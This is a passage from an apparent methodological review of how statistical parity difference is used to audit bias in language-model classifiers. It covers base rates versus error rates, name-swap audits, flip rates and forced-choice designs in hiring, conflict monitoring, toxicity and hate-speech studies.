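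On German Credit, the model classified 98% of each group as good risks, so SPD had to be close to zero. Its accuracy was near chance. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports similar results for small models without instruction training. On Adult, without solved examples, their accuracy was at chance and the gaps by race were negligible. On COMPAS, they gave every defendant the same label, and the paper rightly treats both the accuracy and fairness figures there as uninformative. A reader should check that the model can do the task before interpreting a small SPD.

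### Test sets with chosen base rates

A separate experiment in 2023 varied the test set instead of the model. Researchers drew sets of 200 Adult records in which the base rates of high income for men and women were equal, differed by 0.5, or differed by 1. When they differed by 1, everyone in one group had a high income and nobody in the other did.

| Difference in base rates | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-3.5 gap, unsigned |
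|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 68.5% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 73.0% | 0.46 |

The same model produced gaps on the same task that differed by a factor of almost three. The formula explains most of the change. If half of each group had high incomes in the first set, an accuracy of 63.5% means that the true positive rate exceeded the false positive rate by 0.27 on average. The base-rate part of the gap should then be 0.27 times the difference in base rates, which gives predicted total gaps of about 0.305 and 0.44. The measured gaps were 0.31 and 0.46.

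Accuracy rose along with the gap, because the model already favoured one group and the new test sets made that habit correct more often.

With equal base rates, a perfect classifier would have no gap, so the 0.17 came entirely from unequal errors and chance. GPT-4's gap on that test set was 0.21. By race, the gaps were 0.14 for GPT-3.5 and 0.16 for GPT-4, and by age they were 0.09 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for GPT-4. With only 200 records, the sampling error is too large to rank the two models on differences of this size.

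Later studies often used balanced test sets, which made their results look better than they would have on realistic data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, ran GPT-4o-mini on Adult, COMPAS and a set of 30,000 credit-card customers. They compared realistic test sets with artificial ones with equal proportions of each group and each label. Balancing improved the fairness scores by 36.2% to 138.4%, depending on the measure. An unsigned gap can't shrink by more than 100%, so the upper figure presumably means the realistic gap was 138.4% larger than the balanced one.

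A balanced test set is useful for finding unequal errors, since it removes the part of SPD caused by different base rates. It is less useful for predicting selection rates in a population where base rates differ. Balancing also changes the weight of each kind of error, so it doesn't always shrink the gap. If half the men and half the women in the Adult test had high incomes, and GPT-3.5 kept the error rates calculated above, SPD would be −0.38. This is almost the same as the original −0.40 because GPT-3.5's large gap in true positive rates would get more weight.

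### Reports of armed conflict in Nigeria and Cameroon

A study of conflict reports shows most clearly why base rates matter. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) had six models sort events into categories such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. The events came from the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED), whose staff code each report by hand. For each country, the researchers drew 1,000 events from 2020 to 2024, half involving state actors such as soldiers and police and half involving non-state actors such as rebels and militias.

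Four of the models were general-purpose systems with 3 to 7 billion parameters: Gemma, Llama, Mistral and OLMo. The other two were AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, which the researchers made by training existing models on 81,104 African events from ACLED.

SPD here is the rate of the label "violence against civilians" for state actors minus the rate for non-state actors. A negative value means that the model applied this accusatory label to state actors less often. Treating non-state actors as the comparison group and every other label as favourable gives the same number, because the two changes of sign cancel.

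All six models had a negative SPD in both countries. In Nigeria, AfroConfliBERT was 97.2% accurate and had an SPD of −0.307. Muki and Owolabi call this "severe selection bias" and suggest that the model strongly associates the state with non-violence or legitimacy. But the model made errors at nearly equal rates for the two groups. The gaps in true positive rate (−0.040) and false positive rate (−0.006) were not statistically significant.

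The part of SPD that comes from errors is a weighted average of those two gaps, so it lies between them. At least 0.267 of the 0.307 therefore comes from different base rates. ACLED coded a smaller share of the state actors' events as violence against civilians, and AfroConfliBERT reproduced that difference.

A closer estimate needs the average base rate. ACLED coded 273 of the 1,000 Nigerian events as violence against civilians. Muki and Owolabi don't divide this total by type of actor, but the two groups are the same size, so the average base rate is 0.273. The split for each model, using the false positive rate over all events not coded as violence against civilians, is as follows.

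| Model, Nigeria | Accuracy | SPD | TPR gap | FPR gap | From base rates | From errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfroConfliBERT | 97.2% | −0.307 | −0.040 | −0.006 | −0.292 | −0.015 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 97.0% | −0.317 | −0.066 | −0.008 | −0.293 | −0.024 |
| Mistral | 79.3% | −0.323 | −0.225 | −0.053 | −0.223 | −0.100 |
| Llama | 78.5% | −0.364 | 0.000 | −0.177 | −0.235 | −0.129 |
| OLMo | 76.0% | −0.327 | −0.125 | −0.073 | −0.240 | −0.087 |
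| Gemma | 65.4% | −0.182 | −0.012 | +0.026 | −0.198 | +0.016 |

The table also narrows down the missing base rates. The base-rate part can't be larger than the base-rate gap, so the gap is at least 0.29. AfroConfliBERT made only 28 errors in 1,000 events, which limits the gap to about 0.36. At the lower end of this range, 13% of the state actors' events and 42% of the non-state actors' events were violence against civilians. A model that agreed with ACLED on every event would therefore have an SPD between about −0.29 and −0.36, so if an SPD of −0.307 shows severe bias, ACLED's own labels are also severely biased by this measure.

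AfroConfliBERT and Mistral have nearly the same SPD, but they behave very differently. Mistral was 22.5 percentage points less likely to recognise an attack on civilians when state forces had carried it out than when non-state groups had. Llama had no gap in true positive rates, but it wrongly classified events as attacks on civilians more often when the actor was non-state, by 17.7 points. The results for Mistral and Llama support the researchers' concern about bias in favour of the state well, although the estimates of true positive rates rest on few cases, since the Nigerian sample probably included only 45 to 65 attacks on civilians by state actors.

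Gemma has the smallest SPD in Nigeria and is also the least accurate model. It labelled 46 of 409 battles as violence against civilians and never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. Because it distinguishes violence from other events less well, less of the base-rate gap appears in its labels.

The results for Cameroon show how using SPD to choose a model can go wrong. ACLED coded 362 of 1,000 events there as violence against civilians.

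| Model, Cameroon | Accuracy | SPD | TPR gap | FPR gap | From base rates | From errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 96.4% | −0.116 | −0.038 | +0.013 | −0.111 | −0.005 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 94.3% | −0.058 | −0.010 | +0.084 | −0.108 | +0.050 |
| Mistral | 69.9% | −0.164 | +0.029 | −0.145 | −0.082 | −0.082 |
| Llama | 68.8% | −0.112 | −0.033 | −0.048 | −0.069 | −0.043 |
| OLMo | 66.2% | −0.102 | +0.089 | −0.083 | −0.081 | −0.021 |
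| Gemma | 61.8% | −0.040 | −0.007 | +0.029 | −0.056 | +0.016 |

AfroConfliBERT's SPD is half the size of AfroConfliLLAMA's, but only because it more often wrongly classifies state actors' actions as attacks on civilians, which offsets part of the base-rate gap. Gemma would be the best model by SPD alone, but it misclassifies 38% of the events.

AfroConfliLLAMA's SPD is −0.116 in Cameroon and −0.317 in Nigeria. Muki and Owolabi conclude that the Nigerian context worsens the bias in favour of state actors. But this model's error part changes by only about 0.02, and nearly all the rest of the change in SPD comes from the wider base-rate gap in the Nigerian sample.

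The paper also describes the Nigerian gap as arising "in identical tactical contexts". But SPD compares all the events involving state actors with all the events involving non-state actors, whatever their context. A separate test replaced the names of actors in the text, but its Nigerian results don't compare state with non-state actors in identical contexts either, because the replacements, such as "security forces" and "government troops", are all terms for state actors.

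None of this shows that the labels are fair to non-state actors or to victims of state violence. In one Nigerian event that ACLED coded as a battle, a task force killed two men described as kidnappers. If that description came from officials and the men were civilians, the label treated as correct is wrong. As with the recruiters' marks, neither SPD nor the error rates can detect this, so someone would have to investigate a sample of the events independently.

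Muki and Owolabi recommend training models to achieve parity between actors. If parity meant equal selection rates, a model would have to mislabel at least 147 of the 1,000 Nigerian events by ACLED's standard, either missing attacks by non-state groups or wrongly reporting attacks by the state. Equal error rates would be a better aim here, unless an investigation shows that the labels are biased.

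### Toxic comments and biographies

Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, measured parity in toxicity detection using existing outputs from HELM, a benchmark that ran many language models on the same tasks. Each model was asked whether each of 2,000 online comments was toxic. Of these comments, 1,000 mentioned Black people and 1,000 mentioned White people. The researchers kept the 56 models that had answered every question.

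The unsigned gaps ranged from 0 to 76.1 percentage points, with an average of 12.9 and a median of about 7. Sampling error can't explain the larger gaps, since the 95% margin for two groups of 1,000 is at most about 4.4 points.

Kher and colleagues say that a fair classifier should have a small gap because it should call comments toxic equally often in both groups. This is true only if toxic comments are equally common in both sets. They report that 29.4% of all the comments were toxic but give no separate figures for the two sets, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from different base rates. Different base rates can't fully explain the widest gap, 76.1 points, because even if all 588 toxic comments had mentioned the same group, a perfect classifier would have had a gap of 58.8 points.

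Four models had a gap of exactly zero and an accuracy of 70.6%. A model that always answers "not toxic" would have the same accuracy, so these four almost certainly did that. Another model had a gap of 0.2 points and an accuracy of 29.5%, which is consistent with calling nearly everything toxic. Only six of the 56 models were more accurate than always answering "not toxic". The most accurate reached 72.2%, with a gap of 9.1 points.

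This matters for the method that Kher and colleagues propose, which chooses the model with the highest value of

accuracy − λ × gap

where λ is the weight that the user gives to parity. If λ is less than about 0.14, the best choice is the most accurate model. Between that and 0.3, it is a model with 71.2% accuracy and a gap of 2 points. Above 0.3, the models that never flag anything win. A moderator who cares a lot about parity would therefore get a filter that does nothing. Setting a minimum true positive rate for each group would rule this out.

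In their biography test, sixteen open models classified 30,000 online biographies by occupation, using 28 labels instead of two. The gap was half the sum of the absolute SPDs across occupations, so it measures how much the predicted occupations of men and women differ overall. The most accurate model was right 74.6% of the time and the least accurate 13.9%, but their gaps were almost the same, at 23.5 and 24.3 points respectively.

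The two gaps probably have different causes. Men and women in the data work in different occupations, so an accurate model will reproduce much of that difference. If a model is wrong 86% of the time, most of its gap must come from something else, such as guessing occupations from stereotypes. The gap alone can't distinguish these cases.

Human labels have the same problem. Kher and colleagues formed ten groups of crowd workers who had labelled tweets for hate speech, and combined the judgements within each group. The most accurate group, at 83.0%, also had the widest gap between tweets in African American English and other tweets, at 12.6 points. As with the hate-speech labels discussed earlier, the gap could reflect a real difference between the tweets or a bias that the workers shared with the reference labels.

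### Solved examples, fine-tuning and the cost of equal rates

Researchers have tried to reduce these gaps by adding solved examples to the prompt or by fine-tuning (further training on labelled records). Liu and colleagues tried both with GPT-3.5. They also added examples with the answers reversed.

| GPT-3.5 | Adult accuracy (women, men) | Adult SPD | COMPAS accuracy (African American, others) | COMPAS SPD |
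|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.898, 0.742 | −0.399 | 0.657, 0.663 | −0.423 |
| 50 examples | 0.899, 0.781 | −0.257 | 0.633, 0.642 | −0.252 |
| 50 examples with reversed answers | 0.682, 0.614 | −0.148 | 0.482, 0.412 | +0.028 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.915, 0.799 | −0.190 | 0.611, 0.616 | −0.193 |

Correct examples and fine-tuning both reduced the Adult gap and improved accuracy. Fine-tuning brought SPD to −0.190, close to the −0.17 of a perfect classifier. Examples with reversed answers brought SPD even closer to zero, but accuracy fell sharply. On COMPAS, reversed answers nearly eliminated the gap but left accuracy below 50%. On both datasets, an auditor who looked only at SPD would have preferred the model given reversed answers.

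The examples in the prompt also affect the gap. In the 2023 experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, researchers added 32 examples to the prompt and tested the models on records with equal base rates. When the examples also had equal base rates, the gap was 0.033 for GPT-3.5 and 0.10 for GPT-4. When everyone in one group of the examples had a high income and nobody in the other did, the gaps rose to 0.12 and 0.28. The test records had no such difference between groups, so the models had carried it over from the prompt.

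The effect of examples is harder to interpret when base rates in the test set are unequal. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* reports that adding examples to Adult prompts made the models more accurate and consistently introduced gaps by race. It concludes that the examples were a primary cause of the bias. That may be partly right, because the gaps varied more with the method of choosing examples than with the model. But if a model guesses at random without examples and learns the task from them, its predictions will reproduce more of the base-rate gap, so its SPD should widen even if the examples are neutral.

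If two groups have different base rates, a model that follows a prompt asking for equal selection rates must make some errors. On Adult, where the base rates are 0.13 and 0.30, the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least 0.17. A nearly perfect model would therefore have to become less accurate to equalise its selection rates. The two error rates for GPT-3.5, prompted without examples, already added up to 0.36, so in principle it could have equalised its selection rates and improved its accuracy at the same time.

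The instruction is also hard to follow in practice, because a model that reads one record per prompt has no count of the people it has selected from each group. It could follow the instruction only by changing how it treats each person, with no way to calculate how large a change would produce equal rates.

Reducing the gap between groups can lower a conventional classifier's accuracy slightly or substantially. Kher and colleagues trained logistic regression models with a penalty for differences between the groups' average predicted probabilities. On Adult, the penalty cut the gap by race from 9.15 points to 0.35, and accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 84.5%. On more recent census data from California, with five racial and ethnic groups, the strongest penalty cut the largest gap from 36.1 points to 3.9, and accuracy fell from 81.8% to 74.4%. The initial gap was much wider in the California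 data, so narrowing it required changing many more labels.

So far, prompting has been a poor substitute for these methods. Li and colleagues compared eight conventional ways of reducing bias with eight that used examples in a prompt, on realistic test sets. The conventional methods' fairness scores were 48.3% to 59.6% better on average, and their accuracy was 11.1% higher. Stronger language models didn't reverse this. Fine-tuning on all the training data helped, but it didn't significantly outperform the conventional methods in any fairness comparison.

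### Applying a result to other data

SPD on a labelled test set depends on both the model and the test set. A reader can see how much a result depends on the test set by keeping the model's error rates and recalculating SPD with the same base rate in both groups. The table shows these recalculated values, using the average base rate from each study.

| Model and data | SPD in the study | SPD with equal base rates |
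|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 on Adult, women minus men | −0.399 | −0.323 |
| Mistral in Nigeria, state minus non-state | −0.323 | −0.100 |
| AfroConfliBERT in Nigeria, state minus non-state | −0.307 | −0.015 |

The first gap would remain large, the second would shrink by about two thirds, and the third would almost disappear. An organisation that knows its own base rates can do the same calculation if the study reports the true and false positive rates for each group.

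The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same when the base rates change. This holds on average if the base rates are changed by drawing records at random within each group and true label, but it may not hold for a different population. A bank's applicants could include more borderline cases than a public credit data set, and the model may make more mistakes on those cases, or make them more often for one group. The bank would then need to label a sample of its own applications and remeasure the error rates.

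## Experiments that change only the group cue

In a cue-swap test, the auditor gives the model the same text twice, changing only a name or another sign of group membership, and compares the two labels. This removes the differences between people that complicate SPD on real records such as Adult.

### What SPD measures when the texts are identical

In a cue-swap test, both groups consist of the same résumés, so their base rates are equal. The auditor therefore knows that the base-rate part of SPD is zero without needing the true labels.

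Suppose the model reads *n* résumés in two versions. Let *G* be the number that get the favourable label only with the comparison group's cue, and *L* the number that get it only with the reference group's cue. All the other résumés add equally to both selection rates, so

**SPD = (*G* − *L*) / *n***

When only the group cue changes, the SPD is the average effect of the cue on the label. It can be very different from the SPD between real groups. The COMPAS model that Barach trained had an SPD of −0.272 between African-American and Caucasian defendants, but only 2.7% of its decisions depended on the protected attribute. Most of the gap must have come from other information in the records.

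The design comes from experiments on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the best-known one, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. An employer would notice receiving the same résumé twice under different names, but a language model can read both versions in separate sessions, so an auditor can see which individual decisions change.

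The causal reading fails if the groups' texts aren't otherwise the same. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found this error in one of their own side tests, where a scheduling mistake gave Black names to weaker applications more often. Under one rewording of the prompt, Black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the effect was −0.01 when the researchers compared the same applications.

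### Flips that cancel

Suppose that changing the name from the reference group's to the comparison group's flips 60 of 1,000 résumés from no to yes and another 60 from yes to no. SPD is (60 − 60)/1,000 = 0, although 12% of the decisions depend on the name. The flip rate, (*G* + *L*)/*n*, measures this share. It is never smaller than the absolute value of SPD, and the two are equal only if every flip goes in the same direction.

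Flips also determine the sampling error. Each résumé contributes +1, 0 or −1 to the difference, so the standard error is

**SE = √( *G* + *L* − (*G* − *L*)²/*n* ) / *n***

The standard error for the 1,000 résumés is 0.011, which gives a 95% margin of ±0.021. The formula for two independent samples, at selection rates of 0.5, would give ±0.044. Pairing narrows the margin because a strong résumé usually gets a yes under both names, so differences in quality between résumés cancel out.

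Gao and colleagues asked 14 models to act as a hiring manager and say yes or no to offering a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles matched to 6,006 real job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. They subtracted the Black rate from the White rate, so the signs here are reversed to give SPD with Black applicants as the comparison group.

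| Model | Selection rate | Yes only with Black name | Yes only with White name | SPD (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 443 | 953 | −2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 2,183 | 1,460 | +3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,421 | 1,382 | +0.16 | 11.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 354 | 193 | +0.67 | 2.3% |

GPT-oss-120b has a smaller gap than Gemma-4-31B but five times as many flips. It selected only about 13% of profiles, so roughly 44% of the White-named profiles it selected would have lost their interview under the paired Black name, and about as many Black-named profiles would have lost theirs under the White name. Gemma's gap is statistically significant because its decisions rarely flipped, which narrows the paired margin to about ±0.2 points. Under the formula for independent samples, the margin would be ±0.9 points and the gap would not be significant.

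A flip doesn't prove that the name mattered, because a model can also give a different answer to the same text. If the model's answer is close to a coin toss for 240 of the 1,000 résumés, about 120 will flip between two identical runs. Gao and colleagues used a setting that is meant to make answers repeatable but doesn't guarantee it, and they didn't measure how often repeated answers differed. Swapping one White name for another might also have flipped some decisions.

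Running each version twice solves the first problem. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that a résumé gets a yes under each name. Two runs with different names disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), while two runs with the same name disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) or 2*q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves

**excess flip rate = average of (*p* − *q*)²**

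Squares can't cancel, so the excess flip rate is zero only if the name changes no résumé's chances. However, it is insensitive to small effects that all go the same way. If a name lowers every résumé's chance by 0.05, SPD is −0.05 but the excess flip rate is only 0.0025, so an auditor needs both figures.

If a model gives probabilities, an auditor can compare them directly. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, swapped identity terms in sentences and measured the variance of the toxicity probabilities. For two versions with probabilities *p* and *q*, this variance is proportional to (*p* − *q*)². They then reduced the variance with a prompt that showed the model all the versions together and asked for nearly equal probabilities. The variance may therefore have fallen only because the model followed the instruction.

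Noise in repeated answers can exceed the effect of a name. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports that demographic changes flipped an average of 2.2% of decisions across 11 models, below its noise baseline of 5%. Adding a sign of authority flipped 5.8%, and changing the framing flipped 5.0%. The framing result is no higher than the noise baseline either, although the paper treats both authority and framing as larger biases than the demographic one.

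With more than two groups, the comparison with noise has to allow for the number of versions. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested profiles under names from six combinations of race and gender. If a model randomly outputs yes for a profile 10% of the time, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but six runs fail to agree 47% of the time. An auditor who compared the 47% with the 18% would wrongly conclude that names had a large effect. Morla and colleagues made a similar mistake with scores in an earlier draft. They found that the spread across six groups was 2.4 times as large as the difference between two runs and called it substantial, but noise alone would make it about 2.25 times as large.

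The flip rate should therefore appear beside SPD, along with *G*, *L* and the disagreement between identical runs. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests, already reports each group's admission rate and how often adding a demographic cue changes the model's decision.

### A large test that found almost no gap

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the format of the question changes which group a model favours. Martin Lukk had reported that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage by sending 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra.

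The researchers took 12 profiles per domain from AgentFairBench and paired each with 40 names, ten for each of four racial or ethnic groups. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applications in sets of four. In some ranking sets, the four applications were identical except for the name. In others, the researchers disguised the test by using applications of different quality and balancing the names across them.

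| Hiring question | Black minus White | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Yes or no, through a software function | +1.5 percentage points | −1.2 to +4.2 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Disguised ranking of four, with extra data | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to +0.060 |

The first row shows an SPD of −0.002 with a selection rate of 56%. Lending and triage, with rates of 56% and 36%, also showed no significant gaps in yes-or-no decisions. None of the 36 planned comparisons across domains, groups and formats remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. That includes the rating result in the table, although its uncorrected interval excludes zero.

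A null result is informative only if the test could have found an effect. When the researchers planted a disparity of 0.50 positions in the triage rankings, they recovered 0.48, but they couldn't distinguish a planted disparity of 0.10 from zero. In hiring, the extra data ruled out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the 0.067 positions that Lukk had found for Asian applicants. In lending and triage, the rankings weren't precise enough to rule out a penalty of that size. The failure to find a reversal is therefore most convincing for hiring.

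The yes-or-no interval is very narrow for 600 comparisons between Black and White applicants (twelve profiles, ten names per group and five models). If the decision differed in only one of those comparisons, the paired formula would give a gap and a standard error of 0.17 points each, which is almost exactly what Vohra and Ravikiran report. The models seem to have hardly ever changed a decision.

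That may be because few of the 12 profiles were near the model's cut-off, where a name can change the decision. A set that small can easily include no such profiles, and the researchers warn that it is a limited basis for conclusions about other profiles. Gao and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-397B, on thousands of postings, and found that 5.6% of pairs flipped and that SPD was +1.04 points. The two results are compatible if the larger set contained more borderline cases, although the prompts and names also differed.

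List position mattered about as much as any demographic cue. In the disguised rankings, applications listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, but the interval for the difference between the two includes zero, so the data don't establish that position matters more. In an audit that always listed one group first, the position effect could look like demographic bias.

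When the researchers showed the models the sets of identical applications again and asked about their purpose, the models described 89% as tests of fairness or bias. They had given all four applicants the same rank in every one of these sets. They also gave equal ranks whenever the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they called 89% of those sets fairness tests too. Identical content is enough to explain the ties, so these sets can't show whether recognising a test changes the models' behaviour, for example by leading them to hide a preference.

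### Forced choices and free ones

When a model must choose one of two applicants, every selection for one group is a rejection for the other. If it chooses the comparison group's applicant with probability *s*, then

SPD = *s* − (1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1

A forced choice can turn a very weak preference into a large gap. Suppose a model rates two applicants equally but, when it has to choose, always picks the one from the reference group. SPD is then −1, though it would be 0 if the model could declare a tie. The forced result shows the direction of the preference but not whether it would affect a decision between unequal applicants.

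In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) found this kind of instability in nine open-weight models. They wrote 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney and varied a paragraph about community activities and interests to suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. When the models had to choose between résumés, the selection-rate ratio relative to the Anglo résumés was 0.39, which would normally indicate severe discrimination. The disparity disappeared when the models could declare a tie, which seven of the nine did at least 94% of the time. Under forced choice, the models had heavily favoured whichever résumé came first, and had preferred résumés with a neutral paragraph to those suggesting any of the five backgrounds.

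The same researchers asked models for a yes-or-no shortlisting decision on each résumé, and most models advanced every candidate. For those models, both selection rates were 1, so the parity difference was 0. Every résumé met all the mandatory criteria and most of the desirable ones, so the applicants were probably too strong for the test. It would be better to first find résumés that the model accepts about half the time, then change the group cue on those.

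*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines both whether models choose the right candidate and which groups they choose. In some of the generated pairs, one candidate had up to three more relevant qualifications; in others, the two were equally qualified but differed in race or gender. A valid screener should choose the better candidate in the first case and abstain in the second.

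Selection rates can't show whether a screener abstains when two candidates are equally qualified. On pairs of equally qualified software engineers, Llama 3.1 8B abstained 18% of the time and GPT-5 98% of the time. If each model had divided its remaining choices evenly between groups, both would have an SPD of zero, even though Llama would have chosen arbitrarily in 82% of pairs. Castleman and colleagues therefore also report over-assessment, which for equal pairs is how often the model chooses a group's candidate when it should have abstained.

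When race and gender were stated explicitly, for example through an award from a professional association, the over-assessment rate was 0.14 for White men and averaged 0.24 for the other groups. When the models had to choose, they also selected White men at the lowest rate, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Over-assessment rates were similar across groups when one candidate was better qualified, so the preference appeared mainly when neither was.

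Models that are allowed to abstain sometimes do so even when one candidate is clearly better. GPT-4o-mini chose the better candidate in only 50% to 59% of the pairs that differed by one qualification, and 93% of its errors across all the unequal pairs were abstentions. An employer would have to send those cases to a person or decide them some other way.

Forced choice also affects the largest gender gap among these tests. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman for outcomes such as a promotion or a mortgage. The two files differed, but each pair appeared twice with the genders exchanged. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time, an SPD of +0.128, and the first-listed person 57.2% of the time, a gap of 0.144. For unfavourable outcomes such as layoffs, they chose the woman 48.7% of the time. A general preference for women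 explains these results poorly, because it should have protected women from layoffs about as strongly as it helped them get promotions.

### Identity swaps in comments and emergency calls

Text classification experiments often swap the group that a text mentions. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models on 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a hate-speech benchmark. Each template had seven versions, one each for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. HateCheck labels 325 of the templates as hateful, whichever group they mention.

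All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful texts) above 95%. Yet changing the group changed the label of 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful templates, depending on the model. With "hateful" as the favourable label, because it protects the people targeted, the SPD for women compared with the other six groups was −0.083 for Hy4 Preview and −0.044 for DeepSeek Flash. All of these templates are hateful by HateCheck's standard, so each SPD is also a difference in true positive rates. Random noise would have spread the errors across groups rather than concentrating them on women.

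The models' explanations suggest a reason. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, it called the sentence personal or denied that the sentence targeted a group, but it cited protected status when the same template named another group. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't significantly reduce the gap for either model, and it made Hy4 miss more hatred of immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention.

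Wang and Song conclude that the models apply a different concept of hate speech to women. Alternatively, the swap may change the meaning. "I really can't stand women like you" may be a rude way to address one person who happens to be a woman. A speaker who says "trans people" instead has chosen to mention an identity they could easily have left out. HateCheck treats the two as equivalent, but people might not, so it would help to have annotators label each version separately.

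Swapping identities also helps explain other gaps. On HateCheck's non-hateful sentences, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On templates that were the same for every group, its excess false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 points. Eight of the 13 false positives about Black people were reclaimed slurs, which the benchmark includes only for some groups. Those eight errors still affect Black speakers, but they come from how the model handles reclaimed slurs, not from how it handles mentions of Black people in general.

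*Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader reason for caution about templates. Across three sets of templates, many models misclassified positive or neutral sentences about White people as negative more often than sentences about other groups. The researchers doubt that this shows a real bias against White people. English texts often leave out a person's race when the person is White, so a phrase such as "a White cartoonist" is unusual, and that alone may affect how a model classifies the sentence.

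This explanation is plausible but unproven. Testing it properly would require training a model on text that mentions every group's race equally often, which the researchers haven't done. An easier check is to include a version with no group label. If "a White cartoonist" gets a worse result than "a cartoonist", but names common among White people don't get worse results, the wording is probably the cause.

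Guey and colleagues used such an unlabelled version in their test of police dispatch. They gave 11 models 15 emergency calls in English and Mandarin and asked for a priority from 1 to 5. For race, they compared a suspect described as a Black man with one whose race the caller didn't mention. The result therefore measures the effect of mentioning that the suspect is Black, which could differ from the gap between Black and White suspects.

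Their measure is the difference in average priority. The average priority is 1 plus the shares of calls at level 2 or above, level 3 or above, level 4 or above, and level 5. The difference in averages is therefore the sum of four SPDs, one for each cut-off, and it can be zero even when the individual SPDs are not, if positive and negative ones cancel.

The cue hardly mattered in the six calls that described violence in progress, where the average absolute difference was 0.015 levels, compared with 0.207 in the nine more ambiguous calls. Signs that a person was Muslim raised the priority by 0.385 levels in an English call about an abandoned bag and lowered it by 0.233 in one about a man loitering near a monument. Mentioning that a suspect was Black raised the priority in a call about a drunk man outside a bar and lowered it in one about a man following the caller. Averaging over calls would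 hide much of this variation. The gender effect also differed by language, with an average size of 0.154 levels in Mandarin and 0.079 in English.

These figures leave out refusals and unclear replies, which made up 0.4% of replies in the race test and 0.1% in the other two, too few to affect the averages. But each model gave only 30 replies per version of a call, so refusals concentrated in one version could still change an individual result. For this reason, the researchers also show non-responses for each model and version.

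### Why the hiring results disagree

Earlier hiring studies reached opposite conclusions about which groups models favour. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews these studies and cites one by Haozhe An and colleagues in which models favoured White over Hispanic applicants. In another, by Jiafu An and colleagues, a GPT model scored women higher and Black men lower across about 361,000 résumés. When Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added realistic context to the prompt, they found interview-rate gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes an audit in which 11 models rated women and minorities slightly higher than White men.

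Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models tested. In the test by Gao and colleagues, the 2023 model GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White and male applicants by about 2 points each. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White applicants, and nine significantly favoured Black ones. The researchers attribute the change to later training methods, which is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and so can't show that the whole generation behaved that way. Models from the same family can also differ. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black applicants by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, showed no significant gap.

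The choice of model can't fully explain which group is favoured, because the same model can favour women on one outcome and men on another. In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini invited women to interview 1.85 percentage points more often than men. When Keita and colleagues asked it to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, its estimates were $899 higher on average for the male versions.

The studies also used different cues. Gao and colleagues changed names, while Keita and colleagues also changed pronouns and descriptions, such as calling men "decisive" and women "empathetic". All five models Keita and colleagues tested gave the male versions higher salaries, by 1% to 3%. In a further test on 300 résumés, they separated the identity cues (name, title and pronouns) from the descriptions. Changing only the identity cues raised men's salary estimates significantly in three of four models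 playing a regular recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. Changing the descriptions raised them in all eight combinations of model and role. Where the identity cues had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. Attributing the whole gap to gender would therefore include the effect of descriptions that could apply to anyone.

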